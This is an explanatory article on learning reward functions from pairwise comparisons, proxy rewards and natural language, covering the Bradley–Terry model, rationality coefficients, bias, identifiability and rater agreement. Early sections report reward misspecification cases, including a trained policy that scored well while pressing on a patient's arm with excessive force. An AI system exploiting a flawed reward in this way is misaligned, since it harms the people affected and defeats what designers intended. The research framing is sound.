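# Preference comparisons, proxy rewards and natural language as evidence for learning reward functions

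## Learning a reward function from evidence

A reward function assigns a number to behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and error, the reward function defines the task. The system acts, receives a number, and adjusts itself so that the numbers tend to rise. Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose what to do in each situation. If the reward function assigns higher numbers to the wrong behaviour, more training produces more of that behaviour.

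The reward in chess is easy to state as one for a win and zero for a loss, but nobody can state the reward for most of what people want from machines, so researchers try to estimate it. Reward learning estimates the true reward, the unknown function that expresses what a person wants, from data that people supply. The data may be choices between two options, a stand-in score that somebody writes or measures, or ordinary language. A learner (the program that does the estimating) can treat all three as evidence about the same function, so researchers can ask how far to trust each kind of data, and about what.

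### Why the right reward is hard to write down

Most people could tell good driving from bad, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows that writing a reward function for it is harder. The designer has to list everything that counts, including progress, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' comfort and the effect on people outside it. The designer then has to measure each item and combine the measurements into one number, which requires deciding, for example, how much a minute's delay matters compared with a slightly higher chance of a crash. Passengers, regulators and cyclists would decide this differently. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a candidate reward function fits the interests of all these people. In practice, designers train a system, watch what it does and adjust the numbers.

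Designers often write poor reward functions. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded some way of driving well instead of the outcome itself. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a reward for final success alone may come too rarely for a system to learn from it, so designers add rewards for behaviour that usually goes along with success. The system can then collect these added rewards without succeeding.

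Language models now write reward functions too, often better than people do, but policies can still score well while behaving badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward as computer code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. One resulting policy, for a robot that scratches a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward function while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On another benchmark, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned rewards for walking and crawling comparable to those of the trained policies, which shows that the problem isn't limited to unusual solutions found by training. The human ratings in this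 work came from only two of its authors, but more raters aren't needed to see that the force on the patient's arm was excessive.

### Three kinds of evidence

In a pairwise comparison, a person reports which of two options is better. For example, a chatbot shows two answers to the same question, and the user clicks on the better one. The user does not have to say how much better it is, or why.

A proxy reward is a written or measured score that stands in for the true reward. For example, a video site that wants to recommend films viewers will be glad to have watched cannot measure gladness, so it counts minutes watched. Designers usually treat such a score as the goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating it as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular situations in mind. A reward tested only on grass and gravel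 provides much evidence about what the designer wants on those surfaces, but little about what they want on other terrain.

Natural language is the third source of evidence. It can be an instruction about what to do in a given situation, such as a householder telling a cleaning robot, "Keep off the rug," or a description of what is good or bad in general, such as "Wet paint marks easily."

None of these is a reward function. The click ranks only two answers, the count of minutes measures the wrong thing, and the sentence about the rug isn't a number.

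### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model all these kinds of evidence in the same way. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice that the person made from a set of options, and assume that it is approximately the best option under the true reward. They call this a reward-rational choice, and it has three parts.

The set of options contains everything the person could have chosen. It is sometimes explicit, as when the person compares two answers on a screen, but often the learner has to assume what the options were.

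The grounding links each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. This is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour, and a sentence or a button press is not robot behaviour. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who switches a robot off. Pressing the switch stands for the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the path the robot was about to take. The press therefore becomes a comparison between two paths, from which the robot can learn that whatever it was about to do was worse than doing nothing.

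Finally there is a rule for how the person chooses. Write r for the reward function, c for an option and ψ(c) for the behaviour it stands for. Then

P(the person chooses c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) ÷ the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′.

The chance of choosing an option therefore grows exponentially with its reward. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. When an option stands for several possible behaviours, their average reward replaces r(ψ(c)).

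For a robot that has to find its way across a house, the three sources fit the scheme like this:

| Source | Set of options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The two routes shown | The route itself |
| Proxy reward | Every scoring rule the designer might have written | The routes the robot takes in its training rooms under that rule |
| Natural language | Every sentence the person might have said | All routes consistent with the sentence, each equally likely |

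Other researchers have taken up the scheme. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, as sets of options with groundings, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) starts from the same formula. The formula is hard to apply to some kinds of feedback because it sums over every option. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the options may be infinite for demonstrations and several other kinds of feedback. Language poses a similar problem, since nobody can list every sentence a householder might have said. Comparisons avoid the problem because they have only two options, both known.

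### From a choice to a belief

The formula gives the probability of a choice under a given reward function. A learner observes the choice and has to infer the reward function, which it can do with Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This raises the probability of candidates that made the choice relatively likely and lowers the probability of the others.

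In a small example, a household robot's route starts with a score of zero and loses one point for each minute it takes, a points if it crosses a rug, and b points if it crosses wet paint. The person knows a and b, but the learner does not. Suppose that a and b are each either 0 or 4, that the learner initially assigns equal probability to all four combinations, and that β = 1.

The person sees two routes. One goes round the rug and takes 5 minutes, and the other goes over it and takes 3. The person prefers the route round the rug.

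The route round the rug has a reward of −5 whatever a may be. The route over it has a reward of −3 if a = 0 and −7 if a = 4. So if the person minds about the rug, the route round is ahead by 2, and the formula gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881 that the person picks it. If the person does not mind, the same route is behind by 2 and the probability is 0.119. (With only two options the formula depends on nothing but the difference between their rewards, and in that form it is the Bradley–Terry model.) Belief in a = 4 started at 0.5. After the choice it is

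0.5 × 0.881 ÷ (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881.

The figure 0.881 appears twice only because the example is symmetrical. The choice multiplies the odds of a = 4 by exp(2), or about 7.4. A learner that began with a belief of only 0.1 in a = 4 would end at 0.45 from the same evidence. Further labels multiply the odds again, and evidence from other sources may do so too.

### Where β comes from

At β = 0 the person in this model chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. In the example, a person who cares about the rug would choose the route around it 55% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 3. It remains to explain why we should expect human error to follow an exponential formula.

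Jeon and colleagues derive it from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. To avoid further assumptions, Jeon and colleagues choose the pattern with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random one. If p(c) is the probability of option c, the problem is to maximise −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to the probabilities adding up to one and the average reward equalling the best reward minus ε. The solution has log p(c) equal to β × r(ψ(c)) plus a constant, which is the formula above. The value of β is whatever makes the average shortfall equal ε, so a larger tolerated shortfall means a smaller β.

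In the rug example with a = 4, the worse route has a reward 2 lower than the better one. At β = 1, the person takes the worse route 12% of the time, so the average shortfall is 0.24. Choosing at random would give an average shortfall of 1, and always choosing the worse route would give 2.

The derivation fixes β for only one set of options. If two other routes differed in reward by 4, a person with β = 1 would fall short of the best by 0.07 on average. Someone content to be within 0.24 of the best would therefore have a lower β for those routes. Using the same β for every set of options is a separate assumption that does not follow from satisficing.

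*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a different account that makes the variation explicit. It assumes that working out which option is better takes effort, and that the person weighs the gain from choosing well against that effort. β is then one divided by the marginal cost of information. Some differences are easy to see and others are hard, such as a subtle mistake in a fluent answer, so β changes from one question to the next. A near-even split between two options may therefore mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better and hardly anybody noticed. The ordinary model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

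*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that the exponential rule, with its parameter β, does not model learning or exploration. The formula uses the true reward, so even the person's mistakes depend on the exact value of every option. It poorly describes someone who has never lived with a pale rug and does not yet know whether they will mind footprints on it.

In practice, researchers have mostly set β to 1 or another fixed value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether this does harm. They simulated people of varying reliability in small grid worlds and compared a learner that assumed β = 1 with one that first estimated β from a calibration task, in which the person gives feedback on a reward the learner already knows. When the simulated people were unreliable, the calibrated learner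 did much better, and about as well as one given the true β. Overestimating β did a lot of damage, while underestimating it did little. The rug example shows why. If the true β is 1 and the learner assumes 3, a single label raises its belief in a = 4 from 0.5 to 0.998, although labels of that kind are wrong 12% of the time.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, which is too few for firm conclusions. Calibration helped with demonstrations, for which the researchers had deliberately made the controls awkward. It made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly.

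### Three ways to be wrong about the reward

Noise is random error. It increases the number of labels the learner needs, but it averages out as data accumulate. In the example, it is the 12% chance that a person who minds about the rug still picks the route across it. If that slip is the only label, the learner's belief in a = 4 falls to 0.119, which is badly wrong. But each label for the route round multiplies the odds on a = 4 by 7.4 and each label against it divides them by 7.4, so the odds depend on the difference between the two counts. With nine labels for the route round and one against, the odds on a = 4 are nearly nine million to one.

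Bias is systematic error, which remains however much data the learner collects. Suppose that people habitually choose whichever route looks tidier on the map, and that this habit adds 3 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of choosing the route round the rug. Xing's model also adds a default tendency to β times the difference in reward. For a person who does not mind about the rug (a = 0), the rewards alone would give log-odds of −2. The habit raises this to +1, so the person picks the route round the rug 73% of the time.

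A learner that does not account for the habit treats every such pick as evidence that the rug matters. After ten labels, seven of them for the route round, its odds on a = 4 are about 3,000 to one. On average, each further label makes it more confident in this wrong answer. The learner expects a rate of 12% if a = 0 and 88% if a = 4. The observed rate of 73% fits neither, but it is closer to 88%, so the learner favours a = 4. A learner that compared its predictions with the observed rate might detect the mismatch. If a can take any value, however, there is no mismatch to detect, because a = 3 gives an expected rate of exactly 73%. The learner then attributes the whole effect of the habit to how much the person minds about the rug.

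Lowering β makes each label count for less, which slows the drift towards a = 4 without changing its direction. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β reduced the damage from some simulated biases, such as excessive attention to immediate rewards, but not from excessive optimism, and that it often worked much less well than knowing what the bias was.

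Knowing the bias makes a large difference. A learner that modelled the habit would expect people to choose the route round 99% of the time if a = 4 and 73% of the time if a = 0. A label for the route round would then raise its probability that a = 4 only from 0.5 to 0.58, because people usually choose that route either way. A label for the route over the rug, which goes against the habit, would lower it from 0.5 to 0.02.

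Wrong assumptions about which options a person considered can also bias the learned reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice a cheaper, bigger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, some mistakes of this kind did no harm on average, but others did a lot of harm, and in the extreme case the learner moved towards the opposite of the true reward.

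As Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, no simple model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model can cause a large mistake in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied learning from demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and found that it can. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, since it places the person's departures from the model at exactly the actions the learner observed. Under a smoothness condition on how choices respond to rewards, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model,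 and their experiments with simulated and real people mostly supported this. This is fairly good news for anyone trying to improve models of human choice, but it is less reassuring about the tidy-route habit, where the model's error is large (the learner expects 12% and the actual figure is 73%).

A part of the reward is unidentified when different values of it predict the same data. In the example, b is unidentified. Neither route crossed wet paint, so b = 0 and b = 4 give the same probability to every label, and belief in b = 4 stays at 0.5 however many labels are collected. This is due to the choice of routes, not to random or systematic errors in the labels.

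Whether this matters depends on what the robot does next. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out in general which parts of a reward each kind of data leaves undetermined, and they stress that the gap is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. In a house with no wet paint, the value of b does not affect what the robot does. If there is wet paint, a robot that uses its average estimate will set the penalty for crossing it at 2, and so will walk through it to save 3 minutes, even though the true penalty may be 4.

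A different question can fix this. If the person compares a 3-minute route through the paint with a 5-minute route round it, one label changes the belief about b as much as the earlier one changed the belief about a. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for robots to find such questions. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen may steer it carefully round the stove but pay too little attention to how close it passes to people. The method identifies the aspects of the task that the teaching covered badly, discards what the robot had inferred about them, and asks for comparisons that differ on those aspects. In simulation, it beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

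Bias and lack of identification can also occur together, which makes the problem harder to detect. Suppose a second person does mind about the rug (a = 4), has no habit, and is less careful, with β = 0.5. The log-odds of this person taking the route round are 0.5 × 2 = 1, so they take it 73% of the time, the same as the person who does not mind about the rug but has the tidy habit. The learner cannot distinguish the two people from labels on these two routes, however many it collects. Changing the routes can help. If the way over the rug took only 1 minute, the careless person would take each route half the time, while the person with the habit would go round only 27% of the time. This works as long as the habit and β stay the same from one pair of routes to the next. Xing proves that if they can vary freely between pairs, any reward function can account for the observed choices, given suitable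 habits. The learner then needs another kind of information, such as a calibration task with a known reward, or evidence from a source that does not share the habit.

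## What a choice between two options says about a reward

To turn pairwise comparisons into a reward, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option case of the choice formula above. With β = 1, a prompt x and two answers y and y′, it reads

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number for r. During training it receives pairs that people have labelled, and its settings change so that the labels become more probable. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is for each pair

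loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

If the network scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, it predicts the label with probability 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the predicted probability, so the pairs that the network gets badly wrong have the most effect on training.

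Only differences between scores enter the loss, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the constant added can also differ from prompt to prompt. This is harmless if the system only has to find the best answer to each prompt. But we can't tell from a score of 3 whether an answer is any good, or whether it is better than an answer to another prompt that scored 2. The scale of the scores is also undetermined unless something else fixes it, since doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities.

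### How one comparison cuts the space of rewards

If the penalties for crossing the rug (a) and the wet paint (b) in the household example can take any value, each possible reward function is a point on a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. Somebody who prefers the 5-minute route round the rug to the 3-minute route over it must have −5 > −3 − a, so a > 2. The choice is therefore evidence for the reward functions to the right of the vertical line a = 2.

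Other questions rule out different values of a and b. If the same person would rather cross the rug in 3 minutes than take 8 minutes to go round, a is below 5. If they would rather cross the rug than the paint when both routes take 3 minutes, b is greater than a. The answers so far leave the strip between a = 2 and a = 5 that lies above the diagonal b = a.

A label rules out the reward functions on one side of the line only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, it just makes them less likely.

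*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses this geometry to compare kinds of feedback, assuming error-free choices. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left a smaller region of possible rewards than comparisons, because one demonstration implies a preference over many alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons left the smaller region, because they can rank any path against any other.

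### From 1952 to the backflip

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that it could be used to train large neural networks with a reasonable amount of human time. People watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from their choices, treating a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. That reward model was then used to train a policy, which produced new clips for people to judge.

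With 700 labels per task, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave mixed results. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The best-known result is a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 labels, which took less than an hour to collect.

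### The case for asking people to compare

The usual argument for comparisons is that people can judge behaviour they could not specify, and that comparing avoids numerical scales, which each person would use differently. Another premise is that a single score lies behind people's choices, so a learner can recover the score from them.

The backflip supports the claim about judging, since the researchers had no reward function for it. Lambert (2026) similarly says of language models, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Human judgement can also improve on a written reward. On a four-legged robot task, human labels worked better than labels computed from the task's own reward function, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The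 written reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful.

However, the easiest question to answer is not always the best use of a person's time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users spent 21 minutes with a tool for comparing pairs of behaviours and 21 minutes with a tool for comparing whole groups. They found pairs easier to use, but groups produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions, with an average reward 61% higher. Ten sessions is a small sample, but the result suggests that ease of use is a poor guide to how much a learner gets from an hour of labelling.

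#### Private scales

If one viewer's 7 is another viewer's 9, averaging their scores confuses differences between films with differences between viewers. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, analyse a simple case in which all raters agree on the order of the items, but each gives a thumbs-up to anything above a private threshold. Two items then receive different ratings only from a rater whose threshold falls between them. For items close together, such raters are rare, and nobody can pick them out in advance because the thresholds are unknown. The number of raters needed for a nearly perfect ranking of n items grows as n², whereas the number of comparisons needed to sort them grows as n log n. For a thousand items, ignoring constant factors, that is a million raters against about ten thousand comparisons.

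The result probably overstates the advantage, because it assumes that people compare without error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose almost at random between items so close that few thresholds separate them.

There is limited evidence from real people that comparisons are easier to give than scores. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they report this as their experience, not as an experimental result. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* likewise describes the greater ease of comparisons as something researchers assume. Christiano and colleagues did test whether comparisons help without human judgments, by giving the learner either exact total rewards or comparisons computed from them. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because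 the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, neither was consistently better. So part of the benefit comes from an easier prediction problem and not from how people use scales.

Ratings can also work well if the learner uses only their order. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) take one clip from each rating class, rank the clips by predicted reward, and penalise the reward model when its ranking differs from the person's. The method doesn't require "good" to be a fixed distance above "neutral". With simulated feedback and equal numbers of labels, it ended with higher rewards than three comparison-based methods on four of six robotics tasks. The ratings would also have taken less viewing, because a person must watch two clips for each comparison.

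Those simulated ratings came straight from the true reward, which removes the problem of private scales. In a study with eight real people, some used 4 classes and others 12, and the method still beat an earlier way of learning from ratings. But Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each person, so the scales didn't have to agree. Private scales therefore seem to matter mainly when a learner pools coarse ratings from many people and needs a fine ranking. The participants reported a low workload, about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the study had no comparison task as a baseline.

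A rating can also show that an answer is bad, whereas a choice between two bad answers shows only which one the person thinks is worse. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary one on the border between good and bad. The learner estimates where that border lies, which puts ratings and comparisons on one scale.

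In Fageot and colleagues' first simulations, a rating and a comparison used the same amount of the budget, and the choice between them hardly mattered. They then looked for a setting in which a mixture would do better, and found one where a comparison uses eight times as much of the budget as a rating and errors about the best items count most. Ratings first find the promising items, and comparisons then separate them. In one version, with the largest budget, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 for either kind alone to over 0.9 for a mixture. The result was nearly the same for any share of the budget from 10% to 90% given to comparisons. Recommender systems plausibly resemble this setting, but the simulation lets one user rate the same item many times independently, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

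#### How much better?

A binary label records that one answer won, but not by how much. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of one model that corrects a dangerous medical error and another that improves the wording of two other answers. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although most people would much rather have the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only binary labels on answers can always pick the model that people would prefer overall.

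The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the reward gap between two options from how consistently people choose one over the other. But people would reject both a glaring spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice nearly every time, so the two gaps look equally large. Most datasets also contain only one label for each pair, so nobody directly observes how often people prefer one option.

The household robot avoids this problem because the learner can offer detours of different lengths and see where the person's choice flips. Even if the person never makes a mistake, this reveals the size of a, with minutes as the common unit. Answers to different prompts have no such unit, because nobody compares a medical answer with a poem. Whitfill and Slocum use money as the unit, asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected these judgements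 for more than 25,000 pairs, and the labellers reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice.

A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on binary choices. Some of that advantage arose because only the first model had trained on the quantity being tested. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, the extra labelling time is small, and many projects already collect some information about preference strength and then discard it. Lambert describes labelling interfaces with five or eight grades of preference, which developers often reduce to a binary label before training the reward model.

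### When a single score can exist

The remaining premise, that one score lies behind the choices, has an exact test. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are r(A) − r(B). Add the log-odds of B over C and of C over A, and every reward cancels:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The same holds for a loop of any length. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, a score exists. We can give one option a score of zero and find every other score by adding log-odds along a chain of comparisons. Because the loops sum to zero, every chain to an option gives it the same score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the equivalent condition that the odds of choosing answer y over answer y′ must equal h(y) ÷ h(y′), where h assigns each answer a positive number.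 The score is then log h.

Choices can fail this test even when they contain no cycle. A person might always see that A is better than B and B is better than C, but press the wrong key 27% of the time whatever the pair. They would then choose A over B, B over C and A over C 73% of the time each, so the log-odds round the loop would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. To fit a single score, they would have to choose A over C 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a milder version of this error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is.

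A dataset can pass the test even if the score that fits it doesn't match one in anybody's head. Pukdee and colleagues show that a score always fits if the dataset's builder draws the preferred answers from one pool and the rejected answers, independently, from another. That score is the logarithm of how many times more common an answer is in the first pool than in the second, so it describes how the builder assembled the data. The condition can fail when the builder makes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then no longer independent.

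### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no score fits exactly, training with enough data produces the score whose predicted choice rates come closest to the real ones. They define closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another), averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

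Because of this weighting, the learned reward depends on how often each pair is compared. Suppose the dataset for the person with the unreliable key contains all three pairs equally often. The best fit then puts A ahead of C by 1.37, and predicts rates of 66% for the neighbouring pairs and 80% for A over C. If A and C are compared ten times as often as the other pairs, the gap shrinks to 1.05, even though the person has not changed.

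Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated choices. They built two sets of choices with the same best-fitting score, which matched the first set exactly and the second only approximately. After about 131,000 labels, the learned scores were close to that score in both cases. The predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first set and 6.6 in the second. Most of the second error comes from the form of the model, so more labels will not remove it.

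### How much data a learner needs

According to the same analysis, two properties of the data determine how many comparisons a learner needs. The first is the margin, the gap in true score between the answers it has to rank. An error smaller than the gap doesn't change the order, so rough estimates are enough when the gap is wide.

The second is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the answers that will matter later. If people compare kitchen routes only with kitchen routes and hallway routes only with hallway routes, and the routes share no features, the rewards in each group are known only up to a separate constant. More comparisons within the groups can't then rank a kitchen route against a hallway route. A few comparisons between the groups make the ranking possible but leave it imprecise. Pukdee and colleagues derive a bound in which the squared error in the gaps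 is inversely proportional to connectivity.

They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on questions from one of the four, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
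| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Unlike margin, connectivity can explain why SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets even though it had the narrowest margins. But four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having much lower connectivity.

Widening the margins can reduce connectivity. Developers often generate N answers, pick the best and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens the margins but concentrates the data on the top answers, so comparisons among middling ones become rare. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the main expense.

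They can solve the version in which the rejected answer comes from a separate draw exactly. In that version, the learned score depends on an answer's rank, how often the generator produces it, and N. The score orders answers correctly but doesn't depend on how much better one answer is than the next, which is another form of Whitfill and Slocum's complaint.

### What people compare when they watch two clips

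So far "the reward of an option" has meant the total reward collected in it. For a short clip from the middle of a task, it is not obvious that people judge by this total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call it the partial return and propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the amount of reward that the decisions in the clip gave up. When actions have predictable results,

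regret = best total available from the start − (reward collected in the clip + best total available from the end).

Suppose a robot is heading for its charging dock. It loses 1 point per minute and 1 more if it scrapes a door frame. Two clips each show 2 minutes of its movement. In the first, it starts 6 minutes from the dock, scrapes through a narrow doorway that it cannot avoid, and ends 4 minutes away. In the second, it starts 4 minutes away, wanders in the wrong direction, and ends 6 minutes away.

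| | Reward collected | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doorway | −3 | −7 | −4 | 0 |
| Wandering off | −2 | −4 | −6 | 4 |

Somebody who adds up the rewards picks the wandering clip 73% of the time. Somebody who judges by regret picks the doorway clip 98% of the time, and most viewers would probably do the same. If the learner assumes that the person judging by regret was adding up rewards, it will wrongly conclude that scraping door frames is good, because the scrape is the only difference between the two totals.

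When outcomes depend on chance, regret is calculated from expected results, so a lottery ticket that loses money on average is still a bad purchase even if it wins. Knox and colleagues prove that, under this definition, unlimited regret-based choices over all pairs of clips identify the reward well enough to determine the best behaviour. Clips in which every decision is optimal have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal clips rank highest. Together, they show which actions are best in every situation.

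Choices based on partial return provide no such guarantee. If all clips last equally long, a reward of +1 per minute predicts the same choices as −1 per minute, but a robot trained on the first would never dock. The undetermined constant now matters because the robot can decide how long the task lasts. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often give every task a fixed length.

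When outcomes depend on chance, error-free comparisons between them can also fail to show which choice is better. Suppose a gamble wins w or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it gives 0. A person who never makes mistakes prefers seeing a win to seeing a refusal, and a refusal to a loss, whether w is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if w is 11. If people do make mistakes, a learner can infer w from how often they choose each outcome, so some human error is useful under this model.

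Knox and colleagues tested which account describes people better by teaching participants a delivery game, including its rewards, and collecting 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when labels were few, though both models led to it when there were more labels.

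The regret model predicts people's choices only modestly better than partial return does. Its loss of 0.57 means that it gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, against 54% for partial return, so much of what people did remains unexplained. It also assumes that viewers can recognise optimal behaviour, which becomes less plausible as tasks get harder. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward shown above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This gives the regret model some support, since an indirect path is a poor decision, but it doesn't settle the matter because clumsiness may just be unpleasant to watch.

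The distinction between reward and regret disappears when people compare two complete answers to the same prompt and nothing follows them. Both answers start from the same point and leave nothing more to gain, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The distinction should return when people judge a reply in the middle of a conversation, where a clarifying question may have little value in itself but greatly improve what comes next.

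## Noise and bias in pairwise comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people occasionally pick the worse option, so they sometimes disagree. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a way to generate comparison data automatically, human raters agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs of chatbot answers. Language models rating the same pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

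Higher agreement figures for people can depend on how researchers cleaned the data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. But three to five people judged each pair, and the figure covers only the three labels closest to one another. They also dropped any pair on which even those three labels differed widely. Suppose five people give −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. The procedure keeps the first three labels and records the pair as −2, a clear win for the first answer, although two of the five people preferred the second.

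*Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle several media, gave its raters written criteria for each judgement. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, of 0.70. The raters were a small group of PhD students, and the researchers discarded the 15% of samples without a consensus.

Ratings can also vary with the firm that manages the raters. In the HelpSteer3 data, one firm's raters mostly gave clear verdicts, near −2 or +2, while the other firm's scores clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first firm may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the second firm's prompts, which were in languages other than English, were easier and so produced answers of more similar quality.

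### Slips and differences of taste

Raters can disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. If 80% of choices between answers A and B favour A, everyone may prefer A but choose B by mistake one time in five, or 80% of people may always choose A and the other 20% always choose B.

| | Everybody slips 20% of the time | 20% of people prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for A | 80% | 80% |
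| Two random people agree | 68% | 68% |
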